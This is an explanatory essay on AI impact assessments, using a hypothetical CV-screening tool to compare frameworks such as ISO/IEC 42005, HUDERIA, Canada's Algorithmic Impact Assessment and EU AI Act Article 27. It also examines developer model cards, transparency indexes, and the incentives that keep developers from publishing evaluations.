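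The assessor also has to decide what to count as part of the system. The final draft of ISO/IEC's guidance, *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025), let an organisation assess a whole system or a single component. A vendor will tend to assess the scoring software, but the employer needs to assess the hiring process around it, including what happens to the CVs that nobody reads. Microsoft's form has five descriptions of the role of humans, and an employer would probably tick the one in which people make decisions based on the system's output. That is true for the 100 applicants on the shortlist, but the software has in effect made the decision about the other 1,900.

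*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools used by Canada's immigration department. One sorts visa applications by risk, and the department has published an impact assessment of it. The other, Chinook, condenses applicants' files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers complained of generic refusals, while the department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI. An assessment of the sorting tool alone would miss any effect Chinook has on refusals.

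Some organisations do a short assessment first to see whether a system needs a full one. ISO/IEC's draft leaves each organisation to define "high-risk" and advises it to record what triggers a full assessment. Microsoft lists employment among its "sensitive uses", so the CV tool would count as one. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) reports that developer teams often struggle to get started. Readers can usually recognise a poor assessment at this stage from its description of the system. If the description would fit any vendor's brochure ("AI-powered support for recruiters"), the assessor probably doesn't know what the tool does to a particular CV.

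### Finding and consulting the people affected

Most of the people the CV tool affects will never use it. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which the UN agency wrote mainly for officials who buy AI systems, sorts affected parties into those directly involved, those affected through them, and those affected unexpectedly. For the CV tool, the first group would include recruiters and applicants, the second would include applicants' families, and the third would include people who don't apply because they have heard that software reads the CVs.

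A weak assessment has one row for "applicants", with "faster reply" as the benefit and "possible bias" as the harm. A better one separates applicants by age, disability, first language and career history, because an average can hide harm to a small group. If the tool wrongly marks down 40 people for a career gap, it has harmed 2% of the 2,000 applicants but two-thirds of the 60 who have a gap. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), guidance on assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, calls this share a group's level of exposure.

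The employer can't consult next year's applicants, but it can talk to last year's, to a trade union, and to groups that represent disabled people or carers. Under HUDERIA, the assessor decides whether to consult anyone, and Microsoft's template has no question about whether the team spoke to the people affected. HUDERIA also recommends that team members think about how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. This is useful because a team in which nobody has taken a career break may not think to test how the system treats one.

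The timing of a consultation matters as much as who is consulted. Consultation can change very little after the employer has signed the contract. The clearest sign of a poor consultation is a record that lists the meetings but no changes that resulted from them.

### Rating severity and likelihood

Borrowing from human rights practice, HUDERIA and UNESCO divide severity into three parts: how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and for how long, and whether anyone can undo it. They also assess likelihood. UNESCO provides four-step scales for gravity, remediability and likelihood.

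The rating for the CV tool depends on whether the assessor considers one employer or all the employers that use it. One wrong rejection by one employer causes an applicant some stress and another evening of applications, so the gravity is "moderate/minor" or perhaps "serious", and the applicant can recover. If 30 employers in the trade use the same tool, the same applicant may be out of work for a year. UNESCO's "critical" level covers significant and enduring damage to a person's dignity or autonomy, and its examples of harm with low remediability include economic loss. HUDERIA includes a question about harm that arises when a system operates in tandem with others that serve similar functions, which would prompt the assessor to take the wider view. An assessor who skips this question could rate the harm as minor, which would be correct for each employer considered separately.

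Likelihood is the weakest part of the scales. UNESCO's table defines "high" likelihood as probable and "medium" as possible, without giving percentages, so one assessor could write "medium" for a 5% chance and another for a 40% chance. The employer can avoid this by testing the tool on past applications and recording a result that a later reader can check, for example that it rejected 30% of qualified applicants with a career gap and 10% of other qualified applicants.

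The rating also needs a baseline. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a difference from a world in which the project never happened, which makes assessment partly a thought experiment. Without the tool, tired recruiters with their own prejudices would skim the 2,000 CVs. If they would have rejected 25% of the qualified applicants with a career gap, the tool raises that rate by five percentage points. The employer could measure the recruiters' rate by giving them the same sample of CVs without the tool's scores.

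Some assessors multiply a severity score by a likelihood score. If both scales run from 1 to 4, a catastrophic but unlikely harm (4 × 1) scores the same as a minor but near-certain one (1 × 4), although few people would treat them alike. HUDERIA leaves the method of combining ratings open, but suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and milder harm to many.

People can apply such scales fairly consistently. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five annotators rated the benefits, risks and mitigations produced in 15 workshops, using scales that included probability and severity. Their overall agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But this statistic measures whether raters put items in the same order, so they could still disagree about how severe the harms were. The annotators also worked in law or AI engineering, and applicants might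 have ordered the harms differently.

### Choosing mitigations and deciding whether to proceed

HUDERIA ranks the possible responses to a harm from best to worst, in what it calls a mitigation hierarchy. The CV tool examples here are illustrations.

| Response | What it means | For applicants with a career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system or the plan so that the harm doesn't arise | Stop the tool from using employment dates, and test that it can't infer the gap from something else |
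| Mitigate | Make the harm smaller | Have recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs |
| Restore | Return people to where they were | Reopen the applications of those wrongly rejected |
| Compensate | Pay for what nobody can restore | Pay applicants who lost the chance of a post that is now filled |

"Human oversight" is the most suspect mitigation. At three minutes each, the 1,900 rejected CVs would take 95 hours to read, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work. A sample of 200 would take ten hours. If the plan includes no set hours, no named reader and no procedure for handling mistakes the reader finds, the oversight probably won't happen.

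Somebody then has to decide whether to adopt the system. HUDERIA suggests a set of "zero questions" for weighing a system's benefits against its risks. A team answers them after first mapping the possible harms and can revisit them once it has planned the mitigations. The team considers whether an existing process would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the employer has the staff to control the risks. The employer might conclude that a clearer job advert would cut the number of applications more cheaply than software could. It might also run a small pilot, buy the tool on conditions, or decide not to buy it.

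The approval step varies in strength. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* requires an assessment for every AI system the company builds and approval by the designated reviewers before development starts. In the template, however, the minimum check is for a project manager to verify that the document is complete, which does not show that the system is acceptable. Any organisation that runs these assessments can be asked whether it has ever dropped a project because of one.

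### Recording the result and reviewing it

A good record includes the evidence behind each rating, the objections the team rejected, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. It also includes the figures that the employer will check later, because without them nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that an assessment before launch has to rely on earlier cases and laboratory tests. Some effects can therefore be seen only after launch. ISO/IEC's draft lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including new users, new data, a new location and a change in the law, and recommends doing it before the change takes effect. Microsoft requires its teams to update their assessments at least once a year. For the CV tool, the change to watch for is the vendor replacing the underlying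 foundation model, which the employer may not hear about unless the contract requires notice. An assessment that hasn't been updated in the two years since launch may no longer describe the product in use.

### What the six methods require

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* sets out the text of Article 27, under which the legal duty to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private retailer would not.

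The council would have to describe six things:

- its processes that involve the tool
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise

Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI's effects extend beyond them.

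| Method | Who must use it | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves open | Are results public? | Comparable score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, unless a law or contract says so | A documented process with scope, responsibilities, thresholds, approval and monitoring | The organisation sets its own scope, timing and triggers | The organisation decides | No |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments, for automated decision systems under a government directive | 65 risk and 41 mitigation questions, with safeguards to match the result | Departments supply their own answers and set the review schedule | Yes | Yes, a percentage and one of four levels |
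| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some credit and insurance firms | The six descriptions above | How to rate harm and how much is too much | The results go to a regulator; the article doesn't require publication | No |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Risk analysis, consultation, ratings, a mitigation plan and repeated review | Whether to consult, how to combine ratings, when to review | Encouraged where appropriate | No |
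| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | Nobody, though UNESCO aims it at public buyers | Scoping questions, then safeguards and impacts for each principle | Who fills in which part, and how severe a harm is | Encouraged for government bodies | Ratings, but they depend on each team's judgement |
| Microsoft's template | Microsoft's own teams | Uses, affected people, harms, limitations, mitigations and sign-off | Severity ratings and consultation | No duty to publish | No |

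UNESCO concedes that its severity ratings depend partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". The price of ISO/IEC 42005 is a more practical obstacle to outside scrutiny. A rejected applicant who wanted to check an employer's claim to follow the standard would have to pay 181 Swiss francs for the full text.

### How Canada's score works

Canada's is the only one of the six that gives a number anyone can set beside another department's. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in the version of 28 May 2026, the risk questions carry these maximum scores:

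| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. A second set of questions, on consultation and safeguards, gives a mitigation score of up to 77. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score only if the department scores at least 80% of the mitigation maximum. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the level: up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is level III (high), and above 75% is level IV (very high).

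Take a system with a raw score of 98. That is 58% of 169, so the system starts in level III. If its mitigation score is 62 out of 77, or 80.5%, the deduction applies:

98 × 0.85 = 83.3, and 83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3%

The system is now in level II. With a mitigation score of 61, or 79.2%, it would have stayed at 58% and in level III. That one point changes the level, and with it requirements such as the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. A department that scores all 77 points gets the same deduction as one that scores 62. A system with a raw score above about 59% stays in level III or higher even with the deduction.

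The score mostly measures features of a project that tend to go with harm, along with the safeguards that officials say they have. The impact and decision questions together carry 60 points, or 35.5% of the total, so a system with the worst possible answers on both would still be in level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. The other four areas carry 109 points, enough to put a system in level III even if it scored zero for its effects on people. Real systems will fall between these extremes, but under these weights a high score need not mean great harm.

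Two of the rules favour the department. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the system look safer. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scored zero on it could still reach 87% and earn the full deduction.

The tool's purpose is to decide how much scrutiny a project gets, and a rough sorting may be good enough for that. The 49% is not a quantity of harm. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that handles claims, a raw score of 30 led to level I, which required no peer review and no public notice. Even if the officials' answers were too optimistic, nobody outside the department had to look at the system before launch.

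Scores from different years are also hard to compare. An earlier version of the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials call the tool a work in progress and have changed both its questions and its scoring. Improving a measure is reasonable, but a reader can't conclude much from one system scoring 40% in an old assessment and another scoring 45% in a new one.

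Departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final version online in English and French. Publication may matter more than the score. In an account from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an immigration lawyer uses the published assessments to understand how the immigration department's algorithms affect decisions about clients.

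### What happens when people use assessments

Das and colleagues compared the impact assessment and official peer review of Canada's visa-sorting tool with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found three gaps. The documents emphasise transparency, but applicants could not see how officials reached decisions and pieced together theories from one another's cases. The documents describe one uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on where they stood in the international system of borders and visas. The assessment also did not adequately capture the harm applicants suffered from the waiting itself.

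People who post on Reddit aren't a random sample of applicants, and those with a delayed or refused visa probably post more. The study therefore can't measure how common these experiences are. It does show that an assessment can follow its official format and still miss an effect that the people concerned talk about. An assessor of the CV tool could easily make the same mistake by counting wrong rejections and overlooking the applicants who wait two months for a reply.

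Other researchers have run experiments on how to improve assessments. In *Privy* (2025), 24 AI practitioners who weren't privacy experts wrote privacy assessments of two product ideas. Half used a tool with a language model and half used a template, and 13 privacy experts then judged the reports without knowing which method had been used. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary people read either a short card or a full report and used it to write an email recommending or rejecting a system. Two of the researchers graded the emails.

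These designs are sensible, and the blind judging in *Privy* is a strength, but the studies measure the quality of a document. Thirteen experts can rate an assessment highly even if it leaves the product as harmful as before. To find out whether assessments reduce harm, researchers would have to compare what an assessor predicted with what happened after launch, ideally across similar systems with and without an assessment. An employer could do this on a small scale. If its assessor predicted that the tool would reject 30% of qualified applicants with a career gap, it could have recruiters reread a sample of rejected CVs after six months to check the prediction.

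### Who decides what counts as an impact

The best-known criticism of impact assessments is that assessors define the impacts they then measure. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish a harm, which happens to someone, from an impact, which is a measure that organisations have agreed to use in its place. An environmental assessment, for example, measures pollutants in a river but may never measure the harm, which is that people fall ill or stop swimming there. The vendor of the CV tool might choose the ratio of selection rates between men and women as its impact. Even if that ratio were excellent, the tool could still do harm by leaving someone with a gap in their CV without work for a year.

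The same paper argues that measurement produces accountability only if someone else judges the result and can demand changes. In environmental assessment, the builder and the regulator are separate. In a human rights assessment, a company often commissions the study and then decides which findings to act on, so it judges its own conduct. A vendor that assesses its own CV tool is in the same position.

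*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that only a system's creators have the information and expertise that an assessment needs. As the Institute for the Future of Work summarises the argument, firms will inevitably have some discretion, and regulation that uses assessments can't work without their willing cooperation. A regulator can order a vendor to list the risks of its scoring scheme, but may not know enough to notice what is missing.

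Defenders of human rights assessments reply that the public also judges the company, because a company that ignores its own findings risks bad publicity or a boycott. That may work for a famous brand, but it is much less convincing for the CV tool, because rejected applicants have never heard of the vendor and can hardly boycott it.

A better reply is that every measure involves a choice of what to count, and what matters is who makes the choice and whether others can challenge it. Metcalf and colleagues accept that measures involve such choices. They say a "constructed" impact can still be real, and they want impacts to be closer to harms and affected communities to help define them. On this view, the criticism applies most strongly to ISO/IEC 42005 and Microsoft's template, where the same organisation sets the scope and does the assessment. It applies less to Canada's tool, where the Treasury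 Board writes the questions and departments only answer them.

Selbst proposes working with firms' habits. Development has "pause points" at which a company can naturally hand over information, and a regulator that knows them can ask for documents the company can produce. This should yield better records, but it does nothing about a company that would rather not look for a problem.

Others would give outsiders more power. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals under which developers submit their assessments to a government agency that requires public consultation, orders changes and publishes parts of the documentation. In *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) add that members of the public need standing to sue and a chance to see and contest both the company's documents and the agency's judgment. Such an agency could order the CV tool's vendor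 to pool results from all 30 employers and look for applicants whom all of them rejected, which no single employer can do.

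## What developers publish about the effects of their systems

Employers, researchers and rejected applicants depend on what a company chooses to publish, unless an agency can demand its documents. For the foundation model inside the CV tool, this is usually a model card or system card, which the developer posts when it releases the model.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card describes a model to the people who might use it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card, which researchers at Meta described in 2022, explains how the parts of a larger system work together. According to Reuel and colleagues, such cards should help a reader decide whether to use a system. These documents cover how the developer collected the data, what the system is for, what evaluations found, and what limitations and ethical risks it has. Cards have become fairly standard,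 but the evaluations in them differ widely between developers.

A card can look complete even when tests are missing, because it leaves no blank spaces for them. An employer can find the gaps by listing the seven categories of effect from Solaiman and colleagues' framework and grading the card on each. Reuel and colleagues' scoring scale works well for this. The wording in the last column is invented.

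| Score | What the developer provides | What a card might have on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or a general remark | "We are committed to fairness" |
| 1 | A vague mention of a test or a problem | "We check our models for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "The model scores 94% on BBQ" |
| 3 | A result with enough detail to understand or repeat the test | The same score, with the prompts, the scoring method and a warning about which groups the questions leave out |

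A score of 2 is somewhat suspect, since the 94% might come from an earlier version of the model or be the best of several results. Results can also appear late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report, and its fairness results appeared a year and a half later, when vendors could already have built products on it. Even a card with a 3 in every row describes only the model, not the vendor's scoring scheme, so the employer would need a second document from the vendor.

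### What 186 developer reports contained

Reuel and colleagues applied this scale to 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and to 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and in the other 20 a developer tested its own models alongside other companies'. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Two people separately scored each of 390 items and gave exactly the same score 85% of the time, so the scores don't depend much on who gave them.

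Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. The comparison favors third parties, because a developer that ignored a category got a 0 for it, while outside researchers were in effect scored only on the categories they chose to study. The team also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from its literature search, and peer reviewers insist on detail. The developers' average, however, seems to include the fuller reports that some of them published later. Industry reports published at release, when customers are choosing a model, averaged 0.56.

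The counts for each category are more informative than the averages.

| Category | Developer reports at release with no evaluation | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
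| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 reports, or 8%, had anything on the people who label data and review content, and no outsider reported on them either. The figures for environmental impact and financial costs reflect lenient scoring, since developers could score a 1 just for naming the chips they used, which would let a reader estimate both.

Companies' average scores ranged from 1.30 for Google to 0 for xAI, whose three models got 0 in every category. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Even Google's average was closer to the score for a vague mention than to the score for a concrete result. The averages combine old and new releases, which helps Meta in particular. Its reports on the early models OPT, LLaMA-1 and Llama 2 had strong evaluations of bias, but the report on its most recent model mentioned such evaluations only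 vaguely.

Environmental reporting has fallen furthest. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on environmental costs, and those released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The first group had only 4 models and the second had 11, so part of the fall may come from which companies happened to release a model in each quarter. But no quarter from the start of 2023 onwards averaged above 0.8. The trend for bias is less clear. The average dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next. Another year of data could easily show a different trend.

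To find out why developers report so little, the team interviewed ten people. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society group. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that the company downplayed it "given the current political climate". Another said that firms keep quiet about the environment because they don't want to look bad. A university researcher said that harmful content gets more attention because business customers worry about their reputations. One interviewee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others mentioned practical obstacles, such as a shortage of research staff and the lack of meaningful tests for most of the categories.

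The practical obstacles probably explain much of the lack of reporting on privacy and labour, for which reliable methods are scarce. They don't explain the lack of reporting on energy well, because several developers did report it in 2022. Ten interviews are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers were also to show the charts of declining scores before asking for an explanation, which may have prompted people to come up with reasons on the spot.

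The scores also measure only how much detail a report gives. A developer that described its BBQ test thoroughly would earn a 3 for bias, even though Desai and colleagues questioned what BBQ measures. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that nobody can judge the quality of an evaluation until its developer has described it.

### Three indexes of AI developers

Several organisations publish regular scores for AI developers, and each scores something different.

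*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and whether the company reports misuse. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six.

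The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, though three companies are too few to show it.

The previous year's average was 58. The researchers rewrote the list of items and changed the set of companies between the two editions, so some of the drop may come from a harder test. AI companies may also be becoming more secretive, which many people believe the drop proves. Cases in which a company stopped publishing a particular fact are better evidence of this. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy and carbon emissions from training its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

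This index gives credit for disclosure regardless of what is disclosed, so a company that admitted to paying its data workers badly would earn the same point as one that reported paying them well. None of the 100 items is specifically about bias, which falls under general questions about the risks a company considered and tested for. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to anyone reading a model card, because a model trained on a test's questions can score highly without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

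The chapter on responsible AI in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a simpler method, listing the benchmarks that developers reported for seven leading models, most of them from late 2025. Almost all the developers reported results on a shared set of benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and coding. On nine benchmarks for safety and responsibility, most of the entries are empty, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. Stanford HAI notes that the companies test for safety and responsibility internally but rarely publish results that can be compared. The nine benchmarks include one for bias and none for privacy, energy or labour, so a developer could report results on all nine without covering most of the seven categories.

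The same chapter reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors check each case and rely heavily on English-language media. An OECD monitor, which automatically collects news stories in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because both depend on how many people use AI and how much journalists write about it. If the CV tool wrongly rejects someone, that person will probably never find out, so no journalist will hear of it and neither database will include it.

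The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned mainly with large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which relies most on experts' judgment. For the July edition, seven specialists read evidence about nine companies and graded them in six domains, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which concerns whether a company could keep very advanced AI under control. The best grade in that domain was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

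Nine of the Future of Life Institute's indicators cover current harms, for which Anthropic got a B- and both xAI and Mistral got an F. None of the six domains is devoted to energy use or working conditions. The institute let each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate a company's grade or see how far the reviewers disagreed.

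Eight companies appear in both indexes that give scores and in Reuel and colleagues' study.

| Company | Detail on social impact, 0 to 3 | Group in the transparency index | Overall safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | Middle | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | Middle | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | Middle | F |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | Middle | C |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | Middle | C+ |
| Alibaba | 0.33 | Middle | D- |
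| Mistral | 0.32 | Bottom | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | Bottom | F |

Anthropic leads on the safety grade but comes fifth on detail about social impact. DeepSeek fails on safety but is slightly ahead of OpenAI on detail. None of these results is wrong, since the scorers were looking at different things, but a buyer looking for "the most responsible developer" will get a different name depending on which score they look up. xAI and Mistral do badly on all three measures, which is more useful to know because it probably means they publish very little of anything.

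### Companies that mostly use AI

The employer in the CV example doesn't build models and would never appear in those indexes. Surveys of company disclosures cover firms like it, and people often quote the survey results as if they were about AI developers.

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, draws on public information about 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44% of them publicly described an AI strategy, and 40% reported that their board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72% reported no AI impact assessment of any kind. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO observe that companies more readily describe committees and principles than day-to-day controls.

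These figures cover only what companies disclose. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, writes that 97% of 1,000 companies analysed in the same project "failed to consider" the environmental impact of their AI systems when deciding whether to deploy them. It is safer to say that 97% published no evidence of considering it, because some may have done so without publishing anything. An employer could assess its CV tool carefully, keep the assessment private, and still be counted as a failure. For outsiders the result is much the same, because they can't rely on an assessment they can't see.

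The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 large technology companies. Of these, 77 had published AI principles and 24 had explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of the AI systems it developed, bought or used. Microsoft came closest, by commissioning an assessment of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

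The 200 companies are a mixed group. They include chip manufacturers such as TSMC, telecom operators, and services such as Spotify and Uber, along with companies that train foundation models. A human rights assessment would involve very different work for each. World Benchmarking Alliance's standard is also demanding. It expects a company to disclose the scope of the assessment, the groups affected, the AI functions covered and the results. Some companies said they had done appropriate assessments but rarely gave those details. No company has disclosed an assessment that meets this standard, but the finding doesn't establish how many have done some of the work.

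The number of companies publishing principles for the first time fell from 19 in 2024 to 9 in 2025. The World Benchmarking Alliance treats this as a loss of momentum. It could also mean that most of the companies willing to publish principles had already done so.

The CV tool's vendor may well be missing from all of this research. Reuel and colleagues excluded models that a developer had tuned for one use, the indexes concentrate on the best-known makers of foundation models, and the company surveys focus on large firms that interest investors. A software company with 80 employees and several hundred customers could decide who gets interviews across a whole trade without appearing in any of these sources.

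### What only a developer can supply

Outsiders can make up for some of this silence, depending on whether the evidence lies in the model's behaviour or in the company's records.

| Subject | What outsiders can do without help | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, harmful content, unequal performance | Send the model matched prompts and compare its answers | Results of internal tests |
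| Data sources | Test whether the model repeats known texts | A list of sources and licences |
| Data and moderation labour | Interview workers who come forward | Numbers, locations, pay and protections |
| Energy | Run a model with public weights on their own machines | Energy used for training, and for running a closed model |
| Use and incidents | Collect news reports and complaints | Records of how people use and misuse the model |

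For the subjects in the first row, outsiders already do more than developers. A researcher with an ordinary account can send a model 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and publish the result without permission. But researchers prefer famous models. Reuel and colleagues found 134 third-party results on sensitive content for Alibaba's ten models and 2 for Baidu's two. The finished CV tool is harder to test than the model, because the vendor sells it to employers and may not want to sell it to a researcher. The employer could run the test itself, or let a researcher do so if the contract allows it.

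When a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and measure how much energy it uses. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, nor can they work out how much energy the training used. Sometimes the developer can't give a full answer either. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't reveal even the zip code of a data centre, which makes it difficult to work out the emissions from a given amount of electricity.

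The largest gap in what developers publish is information about incidents. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviews more than 150 documents on what 13 model providers publish about their models after release. The public now has more information than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Partnership on AI found that providers that host their own services can study use without compromising privacy, so the obstacle isn't always technical. Studying use is harder for models with public weights, because people can run them on their own computers and the developer has no record of what they do.

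Outsiders usually cannot verify facts that a developer publishes from its own records. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, several companies gained credit for new information about the human labour behind their training data, and some of them disclosed that they had used none. Nobody can check that claim by testing the model, and a reader who doubts it would need access to the company's contracts and payments.

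## Why developers have not agreed on a common framework

Developers could close many of these gaps by agreeing on what to publish and how to measure it. People give several reasons why developers haven't. The effects are hard to measure, and people disagree about the values behind the measures. Testing takes time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend, and bad results can lead to lawsuits and bad press. Several firms share responsibility for one product. Models change faster than committees can write standards, and competition law makes rivals wary of making agreements with each other.

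### Cases where some of the obstacles are missing

Each explanation is partly true, but energy reporting suggests that difficult measurement and conflicting values are not the main obstacles. Everyone accepts the watt-hour as a unit, and developers can measure energy use without first agreeing on what is just. Yet Reuel and colleagues found that release reports left out environmental costs almost as often as bias. If measurement and values were the main obstacles, developers would report energy far more often than bias.

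Measuring bias is difficult. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed ethics staff at technology companies, who often had no data on users' race or other characteristics. Some used language, region or zip code as a substitute. A team at one social media company instead measured how much individual users' experiences differed from one another. Both methods may work well enough inside one company, but nobody can compare a gap between zip codes with a gap between individuals. Other companies in the study had built central services that gave many product teams the same measurements. So a large company can standardise its own measurements when its managers want to, even if agreeing with other companies is harder.

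The industry has no agreed threshold for fairness because of disagreement about values. But vendors could publish the four counts used to calculate the hiring measures without settling that disagreement, so it doesn't explain why they withhold the counts.

Shared responsibility makes some effects hard to measure. Ioannou's article for London Business School gives the example of McKinsey, a consulting firm that runs 20,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 employees. If consultancies gradually hire fewer graduates as a result, no firm could measure the effect alone. But a developer knows what it pays the contractors who label its data, and very few release reports mention that labour.

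The speed of change matters most for standards that describe the model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A rule that applied only above that amount would have missed them. A standard that describes an effect on people should last longer. For example, "the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist" means the same thing whichever model a CV-screening tool uses. The vendor would still have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

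### How silence can pay

Most of the remaining reasons involve incentives. Suppose two vendors of CV tools, A and B, each decide whether to publish full test results. Publishing costs money and gives critics and rivals information they can use. But if both publish, employers trust the tools more and buy more of them. The profits below are invented.

| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
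| A publishes | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 10 |
| A stays silent | A gets 10, B gets 5 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B publishes, A gets 10 by staying silent and 8 by publishing. If B stays silent, A gets 7 by staying silent and 5 by publishing. A therefore gets 2 more by staying silent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and get 7 each, although each would get 8 if both published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

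A penalty of 3 for silence makes publishing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival publishes, a silent vendor now gets 7 instead of 10, which is less than the 8 it would get by publishing. If the rival is silent too, it gets 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by publishing. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if every silent vendor were caught. If a regulator caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 4, because a penalty of 3 would lower a silent vendor's payoff by only 1.5 on average.

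The example leaves out customers who reward disclosure. If employers paid a premium worth more than 2 to vendors that publish, the premium would work as well as the penalty. This may partly explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The example also treats the choice as a single decision, but vendors compete year after year. Suppose each publishes only as long as the other does. A vendor that stops gains 2 in the first year but loses 1 in every later year, because both vendors then get 7 instead of 8. By the fourth year it is worse off overall. Two patient firms could keep each other publishing this way, but dozens of vendors would find it much harder to notice who had stopped and respond.

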